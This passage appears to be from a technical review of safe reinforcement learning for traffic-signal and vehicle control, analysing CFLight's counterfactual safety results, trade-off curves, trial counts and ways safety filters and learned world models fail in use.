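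CFLight-R's advantage over Syn-R in collisions is too large to be chance variation in the counts, but the counterfactual part may not be the cause. Syn-Q's delay is 3.6 seconds longer than Syn-R's and it has 7.2 fewer collisions, or about two fewer for each extra second. If that rate continued up to CFLight-R's delay, an ordinary method would have about 4.9 collisions, compared with CFLight-R's 5.3. A Syn-R agent with a heavier collision penalty might therefore have done as well. However, each extra second usually prevents fewer collisions than the one before, so the 4.9 estimate is probably too low. Li and colleagues would have to test Syn-R at a delay of about 20 seconds to settle the question.

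The stress test also makes the delay needed to avoid a collision look small. CFLight-R's extra 7.68 seconds per car add up to 4.3 hours for 2,014 cars, or 17 minutes for each of the 15 collisions it avoided. If collisions were a thousand times rarer and the extra delay stayed the same, each one avoided would require 286 hours of waiting. A city might still accept that delay, but it should calculate the figure with realistic accident rates.

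### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues also trained versions of CFLight-R with some parts removed. Together with the Cologne results above, these tests show what the collision penalty and the counterfactual reward each contribute to an agent that also tries to reduce waiting.

| | Without counterfactual reward | With counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without collision penalty | 40.1 collisions, 5.54 s | 33.5 collisions, 10.41 s |
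| With collision penalty | 20.3 collisions, 12.59 s | 5.3 collisions, 20.27 s |

The collision penalty alone removed about half of the collisions, and the counterfactual reward alone removed 16%. Adding the counterfactual reward avoided 15 collisions when the agent already had the penalty, compared with 6.6 when it did not. Because the counterfactual reward also rewards the agent for avoiding collisions, it may work partly by increasing the weight on safety.

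Li and colleagues emphasise another comparison, in which adding the counterfactual reward to the collision penalty cut collisions by 36%, from 6.9 to 4.4. Neither agent was trained to reduce waiting, and their average delays were almost 12 minutes.

### More junctions and a lane change

Li and colleagues then tested CFLight-R on groups of three and eight junctions from Cologne. They compared it with IPPO, the efficiency-only learner they built this version on.

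| Junctions | CFLight-R | IPPO | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.1 collisions, 15.2 s | 30.1 collisions, 7.4 s | 22.0 collisions, 65.9 s |
| 8 | 32.3 collisions, 12.3 s | 64.3 collisions, 5.0 s | 47.0 collisions, 110.3 s |

CFLight-R halved collisions in both groups but more than doubled the delay. Neither test included an agent with an ordinary collision penalty, so the results don't show how much the counterfactual part contributed.

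The test on 100 synthetic junctions did include Syn-R, which had 55 collisions to CFLight-R's 47. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. Li and colleagues report average delays of 3,099 seconds for CFLight-R and 3,162 seconds for Syn-R. If these are averages per car, the average car waited more than 50 minutes with either method and nine hours with fixed timing, even though more cars got through with fixed timing. Such waits are implausible, so the figures may not be averages per car.

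In the last test, an autonomous car had to move across two lanes. The agent observed the speeds of nearby vehicles, decided whether to change lanes, and received a reward that depended on whether it crashed. Over 100 rounds, collisions averaged 0.34 without CFLight and 0.09 with it, a 73.5% reduction. The baseline lacked the whole framework, including its ordinary safety term. Li and colleagues give no travel times, so the safer agent may simply have waited longer before changing lanes.

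### The rover and the tractor-trailer

Vaskov and colleagues used counterfactuals differently, penalising an agent only for violations worse than those its default braking policy would have caused. They tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starting positions. In the table, harm is the probability of doing worse than the default in the same circumstances. Success is the probability of reaching the goal safely from a start where the default would have stayed safe.

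| Constraint during training | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Tractor-trailer: harm | Tractor-trailer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |
| Size of harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Probability of violation, compared with the default's average in each state | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Size of violation, compared with the default's average in each state | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
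| Probability of violation, training from safe starts only | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Size of violation, compared with the default's average over all starts | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |

Limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover, and limiting the size of the harm worked best for the tractor-trailer. On each task, two established methods did worse than the better of these constraints, with harm rates of 6% and 9% for the rover and 18% and 20% for the tractor-trailer.

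The cleanest test of the counterfactual part compares the first two rows with the next two. All four methods compare the agent with the default in each state the agent visits, but only the first two use the same noise for the agent and the default. Using the same noise led to less harm in three of the four comparisons and the same amount in the fourth. With 20,000 starts, the sampling error in each figure is about half a percentage point, but the table gives one result per method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

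The success rate partly measures the efficiency lost to caution. In the third row, the rover stayed safe in 98% of the starts where the default did, but it reached the goal safely in only 89%. But the success rate does not measure speed, so a policy that reached the goal slowly could score as well as a fast one.

The counterfactual calculations and the extra networks they needed added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer. Vaskov and colleagues computed the counterfactuals with the simulator itself, so the results show how a harm constraint performs with accurate counterfactuals, and a learned causal model would add its own errors.

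### Drawing a trade-off curve

A single policy shows only one balance between safety and efficiency, so to compare two methods fairly, an engineer can train each at several levels of caution and plot collisions against delay. If one method has fewer collisions at every level of delay, it is better regardless of how much the city values saving time.

Varying the weight on collisions in the reward is one way to produce the curve. Li and colleagues did this with CFLight-R on the synthetic junction and found the best balance when collisions and waiting had similar weights. They drew no such curve for Syn-R, so the test doesn't show whether counterfactual training improves the trade-off or only moves the agent to a different point on the same curve.

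The other way is to vary a limit on risk. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard form:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ ε

The engineer solves this problem for several values of ε, then discards every policy for which another policy is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining policies form the Pareto front. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) uses this procedure to show how reducing the risk to a vehicle raises the risk to a pedestrian.

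Limits can find useful policies that weights miss. Suppose three policies have these results:

| Policy | Delay | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 s | 20 |
| B | 12 s | 14 |
| C | 20 s | 2 |

If policies are chosen to minimise delay plus w times collisions, B beats A only when w is above 1.17 and beats C only when w is below 0.67, so B is not the best choice at any weight. B is the best choice if collisions are instead limited to 15, because it has the least delay of the policies that meet that limit.

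Li and colleagues tested ten methods in Cologne, and only 3DQN, Syn-R, Syn-Q and CFLight-R are on the Pareto front. CFLight-R is the only CFLight variant on the front at both junctions.

Testing methods at a single cost limit can be misleading. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), every method's reward fell to near zero on two of six simulated tasks when all six had the same cost limit, so good and bad methods looked alike on those two. Two other papers compare whole fronts. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) plots 200 trained policies for each of two methods, and *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) shows that removing a safety filter left fewer collision-free policies on the front.

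Safety and efficiency can also vary with traffic conditions. A junction controller could be safe at night but dangerous at rush hour, and an average over the whole day could hide the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) plots the share of collision-free drives against average speed at six traffic densities.

Without a simulator, an engineer can estimate points on the curve from a log. Li, Wu and Shi used weighted importance sampling for their HIV policies. This method keeps only the records in which the logged action is the one the new policy would take, and gives more weight to actions that were rare in the log. If the old controller showed the protected phase 20% of the time, each matching record with that phase counts five times. The estimate becomes unreliable when only a few records match, which is most likely when the new policy differs greatly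 from the old one.

### Baselines that isolate the counterfactual part

A comparison with an efficiency-only agent mixes the effect of counterfactual simulation with the effect of accounting for safety at all. The following baselines separate the possible sources of improvement.

| Compare the full method with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same agent with an ordinary collision penalty, tuned to the same delay | Whether counterfactual training improves the trade-off |
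| The same agent, trained as often on real transitions from before collisions | Whether the gain comes only from extra practice on dangerous states |
| Simulations with fresh noise | The value of inferring the noise |
| Replays in the simulator itself | The cost of errors in the learned model |
| An override that picks a random safe candidate | The value of choosing by advantage |
| A fixed safety rule, such as SafeLight-Act's | Whether the task needs a learned model at all |

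Li and colleagues' main results include SafeLight-Act, which uses a fixed rule, and agents with an ordinary collision penalty, though not at matched delays. The results include none of the other baselines in the table.

The simplest baseline is a fixed choice of phase. Li and colleagues found that in Cologne, using only protected phases made traffic much slower, while using only permitted phases caused many more collisions. A city could also use one plan on some days and the other on the rest. On a plot of delay against collisions, its averages would fall on a straight line between the two plans, so a learned controller is worth having only if it does better than that line.

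### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy has a probability p of crashing in each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 crash-free trials. Showing it with 90% confidence takes about 2.3/p trials, so *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 failure-free trials for a failure-rate limit of 5%.

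One crash raises the number of trials needed for 95% confidence to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p. The engineer should choose the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

By the same reasoning, SafeLight-R's ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true average of up to 0.3 collisions per run.

Showing that one method is safer than another often takes more data. For average collision counts λ₁ and λ₂ per round, the number of rounds needed for each method is roughly

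n ≈ 7.8 (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, distinguishing SafeLight-Loss's 1.8 collisions from CFLight-Loss's 1.3 would take about 97 rounds for each method, compared with the ten that Li and colleagues averaged. By the same standard, if a new controller halved collisions at a real junction that has five a year, detecting the change would take more than nine years of data for each controller, or about one year at ten similar junctions.

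These formulas assume that each trial tests the same policy. The last rounds of training don't meet this condition, because the policy is still changing and may still be trying random actions. An engineer should test the policy after training ends, with exploration switched off and on traffic the policy hasn't seen. Running both methods on the same arrivals makes the comparison more precise. The result applies only to that trained policy, no matter how many trials the engineer runs, so a claim about the method also requires several separate training runs.

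## How the method fails in use and how to detect it

A controller that passes its tests can still choose dangerous actions in use. One reason is that it takes the candidate action that looks best, rather than a random one, and an action can look best because the model is wrong about it.

### Selection favours the model's mistakes

CFLight has ten phases, so each flagged state leaves nine alternatives. Suppose all nine are unsafe, and the safety screen wrongly passes each one 5% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, and the agent then takes a dangerous phase when it should have fallen back on its default action. If a slow but safe phase also passes the screen in another state, the agent may still pick a dangerous one, because phases that let conflicting cars through tend to clear traffic faster and so have higher Q-values.

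With 20 unsafe candidates, the chance rises to 64%. If the model misjudges either all the candidates or none of them, the chance stays at 5%, however long the list is. Real errors probably fall between these extremes.

Calibrating the detector does not solve the problem. Mootz and colleagues set their threshold using random actions from a log and leave planner-proposed actions to future work. A planner proposes whatever scores best, so its proposals can contain more of the model's mistakes than random actions do.

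The chosen actions turn out worse in the logs than the model predicted. If the model gave them an average collision risk of 1%, 1,000 overrides should lead to about ten collisions, and 30 would point to a problem. To find out whether selection is the cause, an engineer can rerun the same states in a simulator with a candidate drawn at random from those that passed. If the predictions are accurate for the random candidates but too optimistic for the chosen ones, selection is the cause.

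One remedy is a stricter screen. To keep the total chance of passing an unsafe action at 5% with nine unsafe candidates, the screen may wrongly pass each one only 0.57% of the time. But a stricter screen also refuses many more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues cut the permitted miss rate from 5% to 0.5%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 11% to 25% for their best detector, and from 20% to 56% for a detector that used the planner's own representation.

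Another remedy is to require a second model to pass the action too. If each model wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of nine unsafe candidates passes falls from 37% to 2%. The reduction is smaller if the models share errors.

### Searching harder can make the plan worse

Continuous actions give a program more room to find the model's mistakes, because it can adjust a steering angle until the prediction looks good. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this with the model-simulator gap:

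gap = true distance from the goal − distance predicted by the model

A positive gap means the plan is worse than the model predicts. The researchers compared two planners that used the same learned model in a simulated maze. The first followed the model's gradients, changing each action in the direction that most improved the prediction. As it searched, the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not. The second, which used the cross-entropy method to sample whole plans and keep the best, had almost no gap.

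Agrawal and colleagues then retrained the model in two ways. In the first, they ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and added the results to the training data. In the second, called adversarial training, they slightly altered recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model on the altered examples. The table gives the share of tasks each planner completed.

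| Task | Gradient planner | With data from its own plans | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Passing a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

More data helped only in the maze. Adversarial training let the gradient planner match or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time, but it could be a risky way to fix a safety screen. It alters the action but keeps the same training target, so large alterations could make the model insensitive to small differences in steering. Agrawal and colleagues found that overly large alterations made planning worse, but they measured whether plans reached their goals, not whether they were safe.

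An engineer can look for this failure by doubling the search effort. If predicted outcomes keep improving but actual outcomes do not, the extra search is mostly finding errors in the model.

### Overestimated Q-values

Q-values have a similar problem. An estimate based on few trials has a large random error, and the highest of several estimates is usually one whose error is positive. Suppose ten phases have the same true value, and individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10. The agent has tried eight of the phases 400 times each and the other two four times each. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first eight phases and 5 for the other two, so one of the two rarely tried phases will have the highest Q about 69% of the time.

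The standard Q-learning update also passes errors on, because it adds the highest Q-value in the next state to each estimate. If taking the maximum adds 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the error can build up to 0.1 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 9.9. This error tends to be largest for the phases with the least data, so it can change how the phases rank, whereas an equal error for every phase would not.

The causal model also has the least evidence about rare phases. In CFLight, errors in the causal model and the Q-network can reinforce each other, because Li and colleagues train the Q-network partly on outcomes that the causal model simulates. If the causal model wrongly predicts that a rare phase prevents collisions, that mistake both causes the phase to pass the screen and raises its Q-value.

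To detect overestimation, an engineer can record the Q-value at each override and the discounted reward that followed, then group the cases by how many similar examples the training data contained. If the Q-values exceed the rewards mainly in the groups with few examples, overestimation is the likely cause of the failure.

A common remedy, double Q-learning, picks the next action with one set of estimates and scores it with another. CFLight builds on 3DQN (double dueling deep Q-network), but the update Li and colleagues print takes an ordinary maximum. An engineer can also subtract two standard errors from each Q-value before comparing candidates. In the example, this takes 10 units off a phase tried four times and 1 unit off a phase tried 400 times. But the agent then seldom chooses rarely tried phases, including good ones, and so learns little more about them.

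### Errors that grow from step to step

When a program simulates several steps, each prediction starts from the one before. If every step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the error after H steps is

ε (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

When ε is 0.1 m and L is 1.2, the error after ten steps is 2.6 m, compared with 1 m if earlier errors did not grow. CFLight avoids most of this error by predicting only one step for each phase.

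Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that a model's uncertainty can fall while its error remains high, which removes the warning that rising uncertainty would give. They studied a widely used type of model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, ran predictions of 50 steps, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement between five networks. Predictions that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards familiar ones, where the networks agreed again, even though the real system had gone elsewhere. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also predicted too much reward.

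A junction model with this fault would predict that an unusual traffic jam becomes ordinary traffic within a few simulated steps. An engineer can check for it by feeding recorded actions into the model and comparing the predicted states with the recorded ones after 1, 5, 10 and 50 steps. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement is reliable for a single step, so a program should use the highest disagreement along the whole prediction rather than the last value. The program can also stop simulating once disagreement passes a limit, but it would then miss dangers further ahead.

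Kim and colleagues prove that when a program edits a recorded outcome, the model's counterfactual predictions are exact if the model can be inverted and is wrong only about how common each noise value is. The same error can make predictions wrong when they are made before the agent acts.

### States and actions that the data lack

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a video model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in rarely visited situations. They describe three kinds of error. The model can misread the scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from its training data. It can predict much the same future whatever the agent does. It can also predict impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the video game Pong.

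A model whose predictions barely depend on the action is useless for comparing candidate actions, since it gives them all nearly the same risk. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions in a batch of recorded steps. If the prediction error hardly rises, the predictions barely depend on the action.

They also tested three warning signals that need no examples of failure:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and back
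- how much the prediction shifts during the later stages of its calculation
- how much the prediction varies between random seeds

All three measures tracked the actual error across 9,000 test sequences after the researchers corrected for the amount of movement in the scene. Variation between seeds needs careful interpretation at a junction, because different noise values should produce different traffic there.

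Averaging over the whole scene can hide a serious error. In CFLight's grid, for example, a missing car might change only one of 3,600 cells. The detector in *MEND* (2026) therefore scores each part of an image separately. The program can then correct only the suspicious parts, or log the prediction for later retraining.

An override can create unfamiliar states. If a policy has always shown the permitted phase in light traffic, the data contain few examples of the queues that form when the program switches to the protected phase. To check for this, an engineer can sort prediction errors by the number of steps since the last override. If errors are highest just after an override, the training data need more examples of what follows an override. The engineer can collect them in a simulator by triggering overrides at random, which takes simulation time but endangers nobody.

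Hansen and Wang reduced errors by drawing training examples equally from all tasks, so that long tasks no longer dominated. They also used the warning signals to steer the agent towards situations the model predicted badly, which is not an option on a real road. Fifty new runs were enough to adapt the model to an unseen task.

They conclude that these errors come mainly from missing data. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that more data may not be enough once a planner searches for the model's weak points, since retraining on the planner's own plans made no difference in two of three tasks.

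### Treating uncertainty as a danger

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how missing data can mislead a safety filter. They trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two danger zones. The model then predicted that a car driving into that zone would jump to a safe place.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats the model's ignorance as a danger. It has several networks predict the next state and measures their disagreement as

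u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is larger when a prediction is more spread out. If every network predicts the same wide range of gaps, from 0 to 8 m, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the networks give the same estimate of how unpredictable the traffic is. If one network predicts a gap very close to 1 m and another predicts one very close to 7 m, the average is more spread out than either prediction, so u is large. The filter treats a state as a failure, and steers away from it, if the model predicts an accident or if u exceeds a threshold.

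Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that u rarely exceeds it on familiar runs, which limits false alarms there but not missed dangers in unfamiliar situations. The calibration by Mootz and colleagues limits missed dangers but not false alarms. In a simulated driving test, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised to 85%.

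In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures, with conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
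| Known failures, with a model-based version (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, which checks only for known failures, but it replaced five times as many actions. The two conservative methods, which lower the values of actions that the data do not support, did no better than the ordinary filter. COMBO replaced more than half of the actions, yet failures were as frequent as with no filter. The last row shows why the filter should separate uncertainty caused by missing data from ordinary randomness. Counting both barely changed the failure rate but more than tripled the share of attempts that ran out of time.

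### When all the networks are wrong together

Networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, researchers trained a filter on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car 50% faster. The disagreement measure from UNISafe hardly changed when the car entered the patch, and the car hit an obstacle. Agreement between networks also cannot show that a counterfactual is right when several causal models fit the data.

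The remedy in this study is to compare each prediction with what the sensors report a moment later. The filter keeps a radius, q, that should cover about 80% of prediction errors. It widens the radius after an error falls outside and narrows it slightly after one falls inside. It then judges an action by the worst state within that distance of the predicted state, ẑ:

cautious value = min V(z), over all z with |z − ẑ| ≤ min(q, q_max)

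For example, if the model predicts a gap of 6 m and recent errors give a q of 2 m, the filter uses a gap of 4 m. The limit q_max prevents the filter from using physically impossible states.

On the slippery patch, the observed error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers also replayed a real robot arm's failed attempts to tip a tomato into a bin. When camera images arrived late, the best competing filter rescued half as many attempts. Each decision took about 40 milliseconds with the extra search, compared with 18 for a similar filter without it.

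This method has two weaknesses when used to choose between alternatives. The agent sees the prediction error only for the action it took, so a model that is accurate for the permitted phase may still be wrong about the protected one. The filter also reacts only after an error has happened, so it gives no warning if the first large error is the accident itself.

The method's statistical guarantee is weak over short periods. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, at most 30% + 17/T of the errors fall outside the radius over T steps, with 95% confidence. For 100 steps, that limit is 47%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true if the calibration runs contain no overrides.

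### CFLight's noise test and rare accidents

Random errors in the causal model barely affected CFLight-R in a test by Li and colleagues, which used noise at scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on states that range from 0 to 1. At the largest scale, a grid cell with a true value of 0 would read above 0.5 about 31% of the time.

The random errors may have averaged out, or the simulated experience may influence the policy so little that corrupting it hardly matters. Li and colleagues would also have to test an agent without simulated experience to rule out the second explanation.

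This test does not cover systematic errors about rare accidents, and running more simulations does not average them out. Suppose the causal model's training data contains no rear-end collisions under the protected phase. The model may then predict no risk of one in all 2,000 simulations. If such collisions follow one decision in 1,000, a model that never predicts them is still right 99.9% of the time, so its overall accuracy will not reveal the problem.

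Mootz and colleagues found this kind of error in a task where a ball had to travel through a maze with a randomly placed block. The planner's representation left out the block, although it was visible in the camera images. A filter built on that representation met its target of missing about 2% of all dangerous actions, but it missed 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. A filter with its own image encoder missed 3% of those block-related actions.

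A test on 600 pairs of scenes exposed the fault. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other. The faulty filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with its own encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

An engineer could test CFLight in the same way, with pairs of traffic scenes that differ only in whether a fast car is approaching. To measure the effect of a systematic error, the engineer could delete one type of collision from the causal model's predictions, retrain the policy and count how many collisions of that type the new policy causes. A separate miss rate for each type of accident would also help, but guaranteeing a 2% rate takes at least 49 examples of each type.

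### Too much caution

Accident counts can make an overcautious filter look good. The table shows how Mootz and colleagues' planner did with each filter in the maze. The first three columns of figures cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach its goal, and the last two cover all 150 runs.

| Filter | Braked at least once | Stopped short of goal | Reached goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
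| None | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's representation | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Same, also trained on safety labels | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True state from the simulator | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The two filters with the fewest wall collisions stopped the ball in most runs. The separate encoder allowed a few more collisions but let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. Even the filter that knew the true state stopped the ball in 22% of runs, so better detection would not have removed the problem entirely.

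Cautious agents are not always safe, either. In one of Li and colleagues' tests in Cologne, an agent trained only on the counterfactual reward kept cars waiting for an average of 412 seconds but still had 21.8 collisions, about four times as many as the full CFLight-R.

A filter can also trap the agent in a loop. In *When World Models Lie*, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in a simulated robot task after the researchers changed the conditions, but the arm often stalled. The filter's corrections moved the arm into unfamiliar states, which the filter flagged as dangerous and corrected again. If each correction leads to another 90% of the time, one flag causes an average of ten corrections in a row.

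Excessive caution shows up in the logs as long runs of overrides, repeated use of the default action and few completed tasks. Frequent use of the default can also mean that no candidate passes the safety constraint. To measure how much of the caution is unnecessary, an engineer can return to the flagged states in a simulator, run the intended actions and count how many cause no harm.

Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. A separate safety encoder avoids some of that trade-off but requires training and running another network. Choosing the best action that passes, instead of always braking, should also reduce stalling, although these experiments did not compare the two.

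### Policies that depend on overrides

If training does not penalise the dangerous actions that a policy proposes and an override replaces, the policy can keep proposing them. The accident rate then stays low even though the policy is still unsafe, and the danger appears when the override fails or someone switches it off.

A policy's dependence on the filter increases risk even while the filter works. Suppose the filter misses 2% of dangerous proposals. If the policy makes 50 such proposals in 10,000 decisions, one gets through on average. If the policy comes to make 500, an average of ten get through, even though the filter's miss rate is still 2%.

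Neither Mootz and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues tested whether a policy comes to depend on the filter's overrides. Their results without a filter come from policies trained without one, so they do not show what happens when a filter is removed after training. An engineer can test this by training one policy with overrides and another without them, then running both in a simulator with overrides off. If the policy trained with overrides has more accidents, it has come to depend on them. During training, the warning sign is that accidents are rare but the policy does not propose fewer dangerous actions over time.

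A policy trained without overrides can have the opposite problem. In *When World Models Lie*, some runs ended with the task unfinished because the original policy had never learned to continue after the filter moved the arm.

Penalising dangerous proposals, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend, directly addresses the policy's dependence on the override. An engineer can also switch the override off in some simulated training runs, so the policy learns to avoid danger by itself and to continue after a correction, but this causes more simulated crashes and slows training. If the override stops working on the road, the controller should switch to a fixed signal plan instead of relying on the policy alone.

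### What to check first

| Symptom in the logs | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen actions cause more accidents than predicted | Selection of the model's mistakes | Compare chosen candidates with random ones that also passed |
| More search improves predictions but not results | The planner is exploiting the model | Measure the model-simulator gap |
| Rewards after overrides fall short of Q, mostly for rare actions | Overestimated Q-values | Group the errors by number of training examples |
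| All candidates have nearly the same predicted risk | The model ignores the action | Shuffle the actions and see whether the error rises |
| Errors are largest just after an override | Unfamiliar states | Count training examples that follow an override |
| One type of accident keeps recurring | A systematic blind spot | Test pairs of scenes that differ only in that hazard |
| Few accidents, but long runs of overrides and little progress | Too much caution | Run the refused actions in a simulator |
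| Few accidents, but no fall in dangerous proposals | Dependence on overrides | Test the policy with the override off |
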